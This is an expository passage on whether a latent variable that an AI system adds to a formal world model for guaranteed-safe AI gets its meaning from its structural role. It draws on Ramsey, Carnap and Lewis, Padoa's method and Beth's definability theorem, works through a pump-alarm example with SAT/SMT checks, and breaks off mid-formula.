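# Whether structural role fixes the meaning of variables that AI systems add to formal models

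## Formal models and the variables an AI system adds to them

A formal model describes part of the world with a list of variables and the equations or axioms that connect them. A model of an epidemic includes the number of people infected and the rate at which they infect others, and a model of a pump includes pressure, temperature and flow. People can say what most such variables stand for without looking at the model, because there is a separate way to measure them, such as a thermometer or a case count. Other variables have no such procedure when they are introduced. A physicist, a statistician or, now, an AI system postulates a quantity because the equations work better with it, and at first people know only how it connects to the rest of the model.

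Philosophers of science have long debated whether connections of this kind give meaning to theoretical terms such as "electron", and the same question applies to the new variable. In the 1920s, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how to interpret such terms by the part they play in a theory. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that almost anything can play a purely structural part. Statisticians face a similar problem with latent variables, which a probabilistic model contains but nobody observes directly. The question now matters in practice because some researchers want to prove that AI systems are safe, and their proofs would be carried out within formal models that AI systems help to write.

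### The three components of guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this proposal. It argues that testing alone cannot support high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure. Instead, it argues, developers should offer a quantitative guarantee, which three components together produce.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. It must predict what would happen if the system gave a certain output, in enough detail to express whatever one wants to forbid. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It is written in the world model's vocabulary, so a rule against overheating a pump needs a model that includes temperature. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds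 how far it does, relative to the world model. A full proof is the strongest result, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation continues.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a chatbot never prints a certain string. Harm usually happens further downstream, so the proof has to cover effects in the world, and it can cover only what the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 90%.

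The calculation assumes we can tell what it would mean for the model to be wrong. This is clear enough when the variable is a temperature, but much less clear when the variable is defined only by its place in the model. Such variables can also appear in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one might define harm partly through unobserved or counterfactual quantities, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome.

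Many roboticists and machine-learning researchers use "world model" in a different sense, to mean an internal representation that a system learns from data and uses to predict its surroundings. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such representations often leave operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety constraints outside the model. The guaranteed-safe proposal needs all three in the model, preferably in a form that people can read and audit.

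The proposal has lost some of its original ambition. ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a £59 million programme on these lines, which Dalrymple set up. It was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the strand that was to train specialised AI for the job because general-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. He has since become an adviser and Nora Ammann directs the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.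 The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools, applied first to cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. The label is also falling out of favour. The editor of the newsletter "Progress in GSAI" renamed it *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), partly because the old framing seemed "very scifi".

The part that matters for added variables has survived the change of course. Ammann wants tools that let people and AI systems write world models and specifications together. She also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. A variable that an AI adds to the model is one of those assumptions.

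### Why machines extend the models

Engineers can write an adequate world model by hand where they know or control the environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers and self-driving cars as examples. They doubt that a wholly manual model could be accurate enough for a system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Among other options, they suggest having large language models write the world model as a probabilistic program.

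*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) defines a probabilistic program as an ordinary program that can also draw variables at random from stated distributions and condition on their observed values. For example, a program of a few lines can toss two independent coins X and Y, condition on Y being true, and return "X or Y". Adding a variable to such a model takes one more line of code, which a language model can write as easily as a programmer can.

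In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), a language model writes the whole program for a situation described in words. It produces a graph of which variables depend on which, then code that gives every variable a prior, meaning its probabilities before any evidence. Once the program passes a check for formal validity, a standard inference algorithm computes the answers. The language model therefore determines which variables the program contains as well as how they behave.

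In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) uses a language model to extend existing models. His agent experiments on an unknown system and compares the results with the predictions of its current candidate models. When even the best candidate's error is too large, the language model proposes new candidates, which may contain latent variables that no earlier candidate had. On a blood-glucose task, the agent's models included hidden compartments, which account for the delay between an input and its effect.

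Murphy scores the agent on how well it predicts the outcomes of new experiments, not on whether it has found the true mechanism, since different hidden mechanisms can yield similar predictions. In one of his chemical examples, the agent's formula after 15 experiments was the correct rate law for an enzyme reaction multiplied by three fitted factors that did not belong there. The formula still passed, with an error of 0.033 against a threshold of 0.05. That is a good result for predicting reaction rates, but a reader could not tell from the score which parts of the formula corresponded to something in the reaction.

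Before the 2024 paper, Dalrymple already planned for AI systems to extend formal models. Writing online as davidad, he described AI services called "modellers" in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. These would gradually enlarge a formal ontology, the set of things and quantities a model uses to describe the world, while people did something closer to code review. He thought people would find the formalisation hard to build unaided. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still reflects this division of labour, describing modelling languages for teams of people first and AI systems later. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further, proposing a research programme for agents that refine their model and build symbolic abstractions while they work. A reviewer would then encounter new variables in a model already in use.

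### A pump with two alarms

A pump with two alarms illustrates the difficulty. The variables V (vibration) and H (heat) each equal 1 when their alarm fires and 0 otherwise. They are *base variables*, variables whose meaning people settled before any AI extended the model, in this case by wiring each sensor to a bell. The maintenance log covers many equal periods of operation. Each alarm fired in 26% of them, and both fired in 17%. If the alarms were independent, both would fire in only about 7% of periods (0.26 × 0.26 = 0.0676).

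To account for the surplus, an AI system adds a variable Z with two values and gives it the label "bearing worn". It sets P(Z = 1) = 0.2. Each alarm fires with probability 0.9 if Z = 1 and with probability 0.1 if Z = 0, and once the value of Z is given, the two alarms are independent. The log then comes out exactly right:

P(V = 1) = P(H = 1) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

P(V = 1 and H = 1) = 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.162 + 0.008 = 0.17

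Z is an *added variable*, meaning that the AI introduced it and the only information about it comes from the equations that contain it. The *extended model* consists of the original model, Z, and these equations. It reproduces the log and also gives a probability for Z in every situation the alarms can be in.

| Alarms that fire | Probability with Z = 1 | Probability with Z = 0 | Total | Probability of Z = 1, given these alarms |
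|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.162 | 0.008 | 0.17 | 95% |
| Vibration only | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.09 | 20% |
| Heat only | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.09 | 20% |
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.648 | 0.65 | 0.3% |

An engineer who reads "bearing worn: 95%" will probably order a new bearing. So far nobody has opened the pump.

The engineer's reading combines three things that are better kept separate. One is the variable's *name*. Replacing "bearing worn" with "factor 17" throughout the program would leave every number in the table unchanged. The name may still be a good guess about what the variable represents, since a language model's training text contains a great deal about pumps, but that guess is not part of the equations and is not tested against the log.

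A variable's *structural role* is the set of relations the model gives it to all the other variables. For Z, this means the 0.2, the 0.9 and 0.1 for each alarm, and the independence of the alarms given Z. The model contains nothing else about Z except its name.

*Reference* is the relation between a symbol and the thing or property in the world it stands for. V refers to the firing of the vibration alarm because of the wiring. If Z refers to wear in the bearing, then P(Z = 1) = 0.2 is a claim about bearings, which a mechanic could check by taking pumps apart. Z might instead refer to a bent shaft, or to power surges on a cable the two sensors share, and then the same equation would be a claim about shafts or surges. Z might also refer to nothing, in which case it is only a calculating device that lets the model match how often the alarms fire together.

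Does the role of Z settle that Z stands for bearing wear, and does the answer matter to a proof that uses Z? Suppose a controller stops the pump as soon as either alarm fires, and the safety specification requires that the pump run while Z = 1 in at most 1% of periods. The pump keeps running only when neither alarm fires, and the table gives the probability of that together with Z = 1 as 0.002, or 0.2%. The system therefore meets the specification relative to the extended model, whatever Z stands for. But the pump's owner wanted to know how often it would run with a worn bearing, and the proof addresses that only if Z stands for bearing wear.

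Some philosophers would say that this role is enough to fix Z's meaning. On their reading, which the Ramsey sentence makes exact, Z stands for whatever plays this role among the alarms, and there is no further fact about its meaning. Newman's objection suggests that the role is not enough, because too many things fit a purely structural role for it to single out wear in a bearing. An intermediate view is that the role is enough when combined with something else, such as a requirement that Z be a real cause of the alarms, an experiment on the bearing itself, or a match with a concept that mechanics already have. A safety engineer may also reply that the proof does not depend on what Z means. If the specification required only that the pump never keep running after an alarm, it would mention only base variables, and the owner could rely on the result without learning what Z is.

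## The Ramsey sentence: a new term as whatever plays a given role

The view that Z stands for whatever plays its role among the alarms goes back to "Theories", a paper that Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 and that was published in 1931, after his death. His method applies to any theory that combines terms people already understand with terms the theory introduces. Rudolf Carnap, who came to the same idea in the 1950s, equated the old terms with the observable ones, but admitted that observability is a matter of degree and that somebody has to choose where to draw the line. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) more simply counts a term as old if people understood it, by whatever means, before the theory came along. By that definition, the base variables are the old terms and the added variables are the new ones.

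### Five pumps

The logic is easier to follow without probabilities, so consider five pumps at a single moment. Pumps p1 and p2 have both alarms on, p3 has only its vibration alarm on, and p4 and p5 have neither. V(x) now means that the vibration alarm of pump x is on, and H(x) that its heat alarm is on. An AI system adds a new term W, labelled "worn", and two axioms:

1. Every pump with both alarms on is worn: ∀x (V(x) ∧ H(x) → W(x)).
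2. Every worn pump has at least one alarm on: ∀x (W(x) → V(x) ∨ H(x)).

Forming the Ramsey sentence takes two steps. Replace W with a variable X wherever it occurs. The axioms then become a condition that a set of pumps may or may not meet: X must contain every pump with both alarms on, and no pump without an alarm on. Then put "there is an X such that" (∃X) in front of the whole:

∃X [∀x (V(x) ∧ H(x) → X(x)) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → V(x) ∨ H(x))]

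The new sentence no longer contains the word "worn", and anyone who asserts it claims only that something plays the role. A *realizer* is anything that meets the condition on X. Of the 32 possible sets of the five pumps, only the narrow set {p1, p2} and the wide set {p1, p2, p3} are realizers. They differ only in whether they include p3.

The single quantifier has to cover all the axioms together. If one wrote "there is an X" separately in front of each axiom, the set of all five pumps would satisfy the first and the empty set the second, and the link between the axioms would be lost. The general form keeps this feature. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), a theory with old terms n₁, …, nₖ and new terms t₁, …, tₘ is one long sentence TC(n₁, …, nₖ, t₁, …, tₘ). Its Ramsey sentence, written TCᴿ, is

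∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ TC(n₁, …, nₖ, X₁, …, Xₘ)

When there are several new terms, a realizer is a list of things that together satisfy the axioms. The procedure also works on the probabilistic model of the single pump, where it gives "there is a two-valued quantity X such that P(X = 1) = 0.2", followed by the rest of the model's content about Z, with X in place of Z.

### Why the base vocabulary loses nothing

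The Ramsey sentence is weaker than the theory, but the two have exactly the same consequences in the base vocabulary. One direction of the proof is short. If the theory is true, its new terms name things that satisfy it, so such things exist and the Ramsey sentence is true. The theory therefore implies the Ramsey sentence and everything that follows from it.

For the converse, suppose the theory implies a sentence φ that contains only base terms, and take any situation in which the Ramsey sentence is true. Something in that situation satisfies the axioms. If we let the new term name that thing, the axioms are true, and so φ is true. Since φ does not contain the new term, its truth does not depend on what the term names. Hence φ is true wherever the Ramsey sentence is true.

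Axioms 1 and 2 are too weak to illustrate this, because they imply nothing about the alarms beyond logical truths. Suppose the AI system adds axiom 3, that every worn pump leaks oil. Axioms 1 and 3 imply that every pump with both alarms on leaks oil. This prediction uses only base terms, and a mechanic can check it. The Ramsey sentence also implies it, because whatever X is, it contains every pump with both alarms on, and everything in X leaks oil.

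So an engineer who wants only predictions about alarms and oil can replace the theory with its Ramsey sentence without losing any. The replacement does lose disagreements about the new term itself. If one engineer adds to axioms 1 and 2 that every pump with exactly one alarm on is worn, and another adds that no such pump is, they contradict each other about p3. Yet both Ramsey sentences are true of the five pumps, since the wide set realizes the first theory and the narrow set the second. Raatikainen (2020), in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, lists among the general properties of Ramsey sentences that two incompatible theories can have compatible Ramsey sentences.

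Does the Ramsey sentence leave out a fact about p3, or was there never any such fact? Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis answered differently.

### Ramsey: a sentence inside a story

Ramsey compared the sentences of a theory with those of a story that begins "Once upon a time". Such a sentence has no complete meaning outside the story. Someone who adds "p3 is worn" to the theory is continuing the story, so the addition belongs inside the quantifier, giving "there is an X such that the axioms hold of X and p3 is in X".

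Ramsey identified the meaning of a new statement with the difference it makes when added to the theory. Let A be the observations accepted so far, here the alarm record. One compares the Ramsey sentence of the theory plus A with the Ramsey sentence of the theory plus A and the new statement. Adding "p4 is worn" turns a true sentence into a false one, because no set that satisfies axiom 2 contains p4. Adding "p3 is worn" leaves the sentence true because the wide set contains p3, and adding "p3 is not worn" also leaves it true because the narrow set does not. Ramsey held that a theoretical statement is meaningless if no observations could count for or against it. "p3 is worn" passes that test if one may consider alarm records other than the actual one, since it would have been false if both of p3's alarms had been silent.

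The philosopher Joseph Sneed later gave an argument for Ramsey's reading. To find out whether axiom 1 is true, we need to know which pumps are worn. If we can find that out only by using the axioms, our reasoning is circular. Sneed saw the same circularity in classical mechanics, where every method of measuring a force relies on some law about forces. We avoid it if we assert only the Ramsey sentence, because we can check that sentence against the alarms without first deciding which pumps are worn.

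Eliminating the term makes ordinary reasoning harder. If we translate "p3 is worn" and "p3 is not worn" into their Ramsey versions, both translations are true, although the originals contradict each other. We also cannot combine them, because no single set both contains p3 and leaves it out. Ramsey noticed this difficulty and thought it did not affect reasoning within the theory, but he did not formally explain how people can still draw conclusions with a term that the Ramsey sentence has eliminated.

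### Carnap: axioms that interpret in part

Carnap wanted to keep the new term as well as Ramsey's insight. He could not simply declare the axioms true by definition, for a reason that Schwarz, in *Implicit Definitions, Part 2*, illustrates with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things give off: no stipulation can make phlogiston theory true. What people can stipulate is conditional. The *Carnap sentence* is

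TCᴿ → TC

For the pumps, it is the claim that if some set contains every pump with both alarms on and no pump with both alarms off, then the set of worn pumps does too.

Carnap took the Ramsey sentence to be the theory's factual content and the Carnap sentence to be its contribution to meaning. Together the two are logically equivalent to the theory. The Carnap sentence implies nothing in the base vocabulary except logical truths, because whatever the alarms do, we can interpret W so that the sentence is true. If there is a realizer, W can name it, and if there is none, the "if" part is false and the conditional is true.

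That argument depends on W having no earlier meaning. Suppose mechanics already use "worn" for a bearing with too much play, and they measure p2's bearing and find it sound. If W means "worn" in this sense, axiom 1 is false. The narrow set still makes the Ramsey sentence true, so the Carnap sentence is false. The Carnap sentence can therefore count as a pure stipulation about "factor 17", but not about "worn" if that label keeps the mechanics' meaning.

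Since the five pumps have two realizers, the stipulation leaves open which of them W names. In 1961 Carnap turned this openness into an explicit definition with the epsilon operator of the mathematician David Hilbert. The expression εX φ(X) means "some X that satisfies φ", with no indication of which one. The definition is then

W = εX TC(n, X)

For a theory with several new terms, Carnap first defined the whole list in this way and then defined each term as a member of the list. The definition implies the Carnap sentence, so people can use W in deductions like any other term, as long as the Ramsey sentence is true. In the example, W is either the narrow set or the wide one, and the definition does not determine which.

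Other logicians have described this *partial interpretation* in terms of truth values. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an interpretation of the new terms is admissible if it leaves the base terms as they are and satisfies the axioms. A sentence is true if it is true under every admissible interpretation, false if it is true under none, and indeterminate if it is true under only some. So "p1 is worn" is true, "p4 is worn" is false, and both "p3 is worn" and "exactly two pumps are worn" are indeterminate. "p3 is either worn or not worn" is still true, as is "at least two pumps are worn", because both hold whichever set one takes.

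Classical deduction stays valid under these rules, which answers the difficulty that Ramsey left. The rules also make sense of Carnap's remark that further postulates can strengthen an interpretation. Suppose that only p1 and p2 leak oil. If the AI system adds axiom 3, the wide set is no longer admissible, because p3 does not leak, and "p3 is worn" becomes false. Suppose instead that p1 is dry as well. Then axioms 1 and 3 conflict over p1, and no set satisfies the theory. The rules then treat W as uninterpreted, so any set of pumps is admissible and even "p1 is worn" is indeterminate. Holger Andreas, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, later proposed a version that instead admits the interpretations that come closest to satisfying the axioms.

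### Lewis: the one thing that plays the role

Lewis disliked both of the options that Carnap's approach leaves when there are several realizers. If the new term names an arbitrarily chosen one, or names nothing in particular, then a theory looks like a mere calculating device, and he thought we understand the terms of a true theory better than that. He therefore required a unique realizer. The new term names the one thing that plays the role. If nothing plays it, or more than one thing does, the term names nothing:

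W = the X such that, for every Y, TC(n, Y) if and only if Y = X

Nothing plays the role of phlogiston, so the word names nothing. In the five-pump example, two sets play the role of W, so W also names nothing, and "p1 is worn" is false even though both sets contain p1. A rule that no worn pump may run would then hold trivially, since no pump would be worn. The table compares the three accounts using only axioms 1 and 2.

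| Pump | Alarms on | Ramsey: can one consistently add "it is worn"? | Ramsey: can one consistently add "it is not worn"? | Three-valued semantics: "it is worn" | Lewis in 1970: "it is worn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p2 | Both | Yes | No | True | False |
| p3 | Vibration only | Yes | Yes | Indeterminate | False |
| p4, p5 | Neither | No | Yes | False | False |

Lewis's definition also changes what the theory predicts. Under that definition, the theory implies that there is exactly one realizer, which is a stronger claim than the Ramsey sentence. In the example, each pump with exactly one alarm on can be put into the set or left out, so k such pumps give 2ᵏ realizers, and there is exactly one realizer only when k = 0. Axioms 1 and 2 therefore imply that no pump ever has exactly one alarm on. Pump p3 does, so the theory is false on Lewis's reading, though it is true on Carnap's.

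Lewis proposed to settle the matter by asking how people would react if they discovered that a theory had several realizers. Calling the theory false would support his account, and calling it true would support Carnap's. If they could not decide, the two accounts would be rival proposals, and people could choose either. A mechanic who learned that two sets fit would probably call the axioms incomplete and ask for another axiom, which does not clearly support either account.

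Lewis claimed only that scientists may reasonably hope that a good theory in fact has one realizer, not that it could never have several. The logician John Winnie had proved that no scientific theory is uniquely realized, but his proof allowed old terms such as "bigger than" to change their meaning when applied to the newly postulated things. Lewis kept the meaning of the old terms fixed everywhere, so the proof does not apply to his account. He also pointed out that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizers but more likely to have none. For example, Axiom 3 leaves one realizer if only p3 is dry, and none if p1 is dry too.

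Uniqueness matters most when someone opens the pumps. Suppose a mechanic finds scored bearings in p1 and p2 and in no other pump. Lewis argued that "being worn is having a scored bearing" can then follow from the definition of W, whereas most philosophers of science at the time considered it a further hypothesis, which one might adopt because it is simple. If W names whatever uniquely plays the role, and having a scored bearing uniquely plays it, then the two must be the same. This identity does not follow from axioms 1 and 2 alone, because the wide set also plays the role. It does follow if we add axiom 3 and p3 is dry.

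Strictly, Lewis's realizers are properties, not sets, and two properties can belong to the same pumps. If p1 and p2 happen to be the only pumps made in March, then "made in March" fits the axioms as well as "has a scored bearing" does. To tell these properties apart, a theory needs old terms that do more than sort pumps into groups. Lewis allowed such terms, including "because" and "it is a law that".

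Lewis later softened his position. *Naming the Colours* (Lewis 1997) still divides a theory into a claim that something plays a role and a decision to name it, with entropy as the example, but now lets the name refer to something that plays the role "near enough". By 1994, in *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis had also changed his mind about roles with two occupants. He preferred to call the name ambiguous, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. On this view "worn" refers ambiguously to the narrow set and the wide one, and "p1 is worn" can be true again because it is true on both readings. For the five pumps, Lewis's later view is close to Carnap's.

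### Objections to Lewis's definitions

Many critics doubt that it is reasonable to expect uniqueness. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz noted in 2005 that when the new terms are relations or functions, the evidence almost never fully determines them. Temperature, for example, is fixed only for objects that somebody has measured, at least indirectly. Pump p3 is a small-scale example. Schurz suggested restricting the candidates to properties that correspond to natural kinds, as Lewis had come to do, though whether such a restriction can be justified is a separate question.

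Raatikainen criticizes the "Canberra Plan", a programme that applies Lewis's method to concepts such as mind and colour. He argues that its formal side has serious technical problems and that its supporters rarely examine the method they rely on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, permutation arguments pose a severe problem for Lewis. These arguments swap the things a term might apply to while keeping the theory true. Suppose an axiom requires that exactly one of the pumps with both alarms on be worn. If {p1} fits the term "worn", so does {p2}, because swapping the two pumps leaves the alarm record unchanged. More axioms of the same kind would not help, since the vocabulary of alarms does not distinguish p1 from p2.

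Raatikainen also asks how the old terms got their meaning. If each came from an earlier theory in the same way, and that theory's terms from a still earlier one, language might never connect with anything outside itself. Lewis saw this danger too. The chain has to end in terms that people understand by other means, as they understand "alarm" by hearing the bell and knowing the wiring.

It is also unclear which axioms belong to the definition. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) says the main puzzle about theoretical definitions is that nothing seems to decide this. That worn pumps leak oil could be part of what "worn" means, or it could be something the AI system found out about worn pumps. If it is part of the meaning, then p3, which is dry, is not worn. If it is a finding, the definition consists of axioms 1 and 2 and still has two realizers. Papineau thinks definitions are imprecise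 in this way, but that the imprecision does not normally make reference indeterminate. In a mature science, many different selections of assumptions may single out the same thing. An AI system's new variable may have only a few axioms, and then the selection can matter a great deal.

George Bealer argued in 1978 that Lewis had not given definitions at all, either proper explicit ones or functional ones. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) uses "functional definition" to mean one that uniquely specifies a new term using the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Balcarras agrees with Bealer's objection but defends Lewis's approach with qualifications.

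The defence is partly about logic. Lewis wanted his definitions to come out true even when the theory fails and the new term is empty, so he used a *free logic*, which allows names that name nothing. In the system he chose, any identity between two empty names is true, so if "phlogiston" and "wornness" are both empty, then phlogiston is wornness. Balcarras (2026), in *Defining Theoretical Terms*, finds this implausible and argues that a weaker free logic serves Lewis better, with classical second-order logic, which quantifies over sets or properties directly, as an alternative. These repairs change what one may infer from an empty term, but they keep the requirement of unique realization. Balcarras defends this requirement, on which a theory that introduces a new term is true only if exactly one thing plays the term's role. For the AI system with five pumps, axioms 1 and 2 are therefore not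 yet a true theory of wear, and the system needs an axiom that settles the case of p3.

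## When axioms leave a new variable only one interpretation

Lewis required that exactly one thing play the role of W. Whether that is true depends on which alarms are on, so it can change from day to day. Anyone relying on a variable will want to know whether its axioms allow it only one interpretation, whatever values the base variables take. Logicians have defined this property exactly, and a computer can test for it.

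### Implicit and explicit definition

In logic, a *model* of some axioms is any collection of objects, together with a choice of which objects each symbol applies to, that makes the axioms true. The axioms *implicitly define* W if any two of their models that contain the same objects and agree on every base symbol also agree on W. They *explicitly define* W if they imply

∀x (W(x) ↔ φ(x))

for some formula φ that contains only base symbols. Dewar, in *Structure and Equivalence*, warns against confusing this with a looser usage, in which David Hilbert's axioms of geometry "implicitly define" the words they contain. In the looser sense any axioms define their terms. In the exact sense many axioms fail to.

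An implicit definition allows W at most one interpretation for given base facts. There may be none, so axioms can implicitly define W and still be false of the pumps. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Beth definability theorem* distinguishes having at most one interpretation from the stronger condition of having exactly one, which is closer to what Lewis wanted.

### Padoa's method

The test goes back to Alessandro Padoa, whose contribution nLab's *Beth definability theorem* dates to 1900. It has three steps:

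1. Write out the axioms a second time, with a fresh symbol W′ in place of W and the base symbols unchanged.
2. Add the claim that the two symbols disagree somewhere: ∃x (W(x) ∧ ¬W′(x)).
3. Look for a model of everything together. If there is one, it contains two interpretations of W that fit the same base facts. If there is none, the axioms implicitly define W.

Given axioms 1 and 2 and the alarm record of the five pumps, the test checks whether any pump can be W but not W′. Pumps p1 and p2 cannot, because both alarms are on for each of them and the copy of axiom 1 makes them W′. Pumps p4 and p5 cannot be W, because axiom 2 requires an alarm. The axioms allow p3 to be W but not W′, so the test returns p3, with {p1, p2, p3} as one interpretation and {p1, p2} as the other.

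That run kept the record fixed. An implicit definition has to work for every record, so the full test also varies the base symbols, keeping them the same for W and W′. If the AI system adds axiom 3, that every worn pump leaks oil, and only p1 and p2 leak, the actual record leaves one interpretation. The full test still finds a disagreement, over an imaginary pump that leaks and has one alarm on. To exclude it, the system can add axiom 4, that every pump that leaks oil and has at least one alarm on is worn. The full test can then find no disagreement, because any pump that is W has an alarm on (axiom 2) and leaks (axiom 3), so the copy of axiom 4 for W′ makes it W′ too.

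| Axioms | Where W and W′ can differ on the actual record, with only p1 and p2 leaking | Where they can differ on some record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | p3 | Any pump with exactly one alarm on |
| 1 to 3 | Nowhere | A leaking pump with exactly one alarm on |
| 1 to 4 | Nowhere | Nowhere |

With axioms 1 to 3, W meets Lewis's demand in this plant, but only because no pump here leaks with a single alarm on.

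### Beth's theorem

If two models have the same base facts but differ on W, the axioms cannot explicitly define W, because a defining formula φ would give the same answers in both. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over objects but not over sets of objects. He showed that if first-order axioms implicitly define W, they also explicitly define it. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) describes this result as the completeness of Padoa's method, meaning that whenever W has no explicit definition, there are two models with the same base facts that differ on W.

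The usual proof relies on a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. If one formula implies another, there is a third formula between them, an *interpolant*, which the first implies, which implies the second, and which contains only symbols that the two share. Write T for the axioms, T′ for the copy, and c for an arbitrary object. (First-order proofs use only finitely many axioms, so T can be a single sentence.) If T implicitly defines W, then T and T′ together imply that c is W′ whenever it is W. Rearranged, this becomes

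T ∧ W(c) implies T′ → W′(c)

The left side does not contain W′ and the right side does not contain W, so an interpolant θ(c) contains neither. By interpolation, T implies W(c) → θ(c), and T′ implies θ(c) → W′(c). Renaming W′ to W in the second implication shows that T implies θ(c) → W(c). Hence T implies W(x) ↔ θ(x) for every x, so θ defines W.

For the pumps, "W(c) together with the axioms" implies that c leaks and has an alarm on. That, with the copy of axiom 4, implies W′(c). So the definition reads

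W(x) ↔ (V(x) ∨ H(x)) ∧ O(x)

where O(x) means that x leaks oil. If we put the right-hand side in place of W, axioms 2 to 4 become logical truths and axiom 1 becomes "every pump with both alarms on leaks oil". The four axioms thus combine a definition with one prediction about the base variables. By the traditional standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions, a definition should prove nothing new in the old vocabulary, so only the first part counts as one.

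"At least two of the three signs (vibration, heat, oil) are present" is an equally correct definition under the axioms. The two definitions give different results only for a pump with both alarms on and no leak, which axioms 1 and 3 exclude. If such a pump exists, the theory is false, and a program using one definition will classify the pump as worn while a program using the other will not.

### How solvers run the test

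Axioms 1 to 4 concern one pump at a time, so the full test reduces to a question about a single pump with true-or-false variables v, h, o, w and w′. If F stands for the four axioms, the question is whether

F(v, h, o, w) ∧ F(v, h, o, w′) ∧ w ∧ ¬w′

can be true. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true, answers it directly. If it finds values, they show which base facts leave w open. If none exist, the solver can produce a proof by *resolution*, which repeatedly combines "A or p" with "B or not p" into "A or B" until it reaches a contradiction. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, explain how to extract an interpolant from such a proof, and with it an explicit definition.

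Several tools do this on large formulas. *Arjun* (2021) looks for a small set of variables that fixes all the others. It builds on a method by Lagniez and colleagues that calls a solver once for each candidate variable, with limited effort, and treats a timeout as a disagreement. A timeout can therefore make the method keep a variable that has a definition, but never discard one that lacks a definition. *Certified DQBF Solving by Definition Extraction* (2021) uses an interpolating solver to write the definitions out. When a specification does not fix an output, the program Manthan, which *Engineering an Efficient Boolean Functional Synthesis Engine* (2021) develops further, has to choose a function for it. Manthan samples solutions, fits a decision tree to them as a candidate function, and repairs the candidate whenever a solver finds a counterexample. This resembles Carnap's epsilon operator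 in that the program picks something that satisfies the axioms although they do not single it out.

AI systems often add several variables at once, and the test then has to copy all of them. Suppose a system adds "worn" and "sound" with the axiom that every pump is exactly one of the two. If we copy only "worn" and leave "sound" unchanged, the test shows that "worn" is definable as "not sound". If we copy both, it shows that the alarms determine neither variable.

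SMT solvers extend SAT solvers to formulas about numbers and other data. Suppose the base variables are the pressure difference P across a pipe and the flow F through it, and the AI system adds a resistance R with the axiom P = F × R. To apply Padoa's test, we look for numbers with F × R = F × R′ and R ≠ R′. A solver can return F = 0, P = 0, R = 1 and R′ = 2, so the axiom does not fix R. If we add an axiom requiring F > 0, no such numbers exist, and the definition is R = P/F. This definition uses division, which belongs to the background theory of arithmetic. Ten Cate and Comer show that interpolants may need such background symbols.

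No solver can always finish for general first-order axioms. A systematic search for a proof will eventually succeed if W has a definition, but it may run forever if W has none.

### Where the theorem holds

In propositional logic, the logic of a fixed list of true-or-false variables, the theorem holds and the proof is the same. In first-order logic, the theorem holds only if infinite models are included. *Definability Theory Course Notes* (Andréka and Németi, 2014) shows this with the numbers from 0 to k and the single base notion "next number". Two conditions fix the set of even numbers: 0 belongs to it, and of any two consecutive numbers exactly one does. For k = 100, a first-order formula can define the set by listing its 51 numbers, each identified by its number of steps from 0. A larger k needs a longer list, and no single formula works for every k.

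To prove this, Andréka and Németi construct an infinite chain that satisfies every first-order sentence true of all the finite ones. Some of its numbers are infinitely far from both ends. Shifting all of these numbers up by one step preserves every relation, so a formula that is true of one of them is also true of the next, whereas "even" must be true of only one of the two. A verifier that considers only finite models could therefore find that an added variable has only one possible interpretation in each model, although no single formula defines it in all of them.

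The same authors show that the theorem concerns theories, not single structures. In the infinite sequence 0, 1, 2, …, the two conditions again fix the even numbers, but no first-order formula defines them. Van Benthem (2025) observes in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that many philosophical discussions concern one world, not all models of a theory. Lewis's requirement also concerns one world, so a new term can meet it without having a first-order definition.

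Second-order logic also quantifies over sets, and there the definition of W comes free. If T(X) is a single axiom that exactly one set satisfies, then

W(x) ↔ ∃X (T(X) ∧ X(x))

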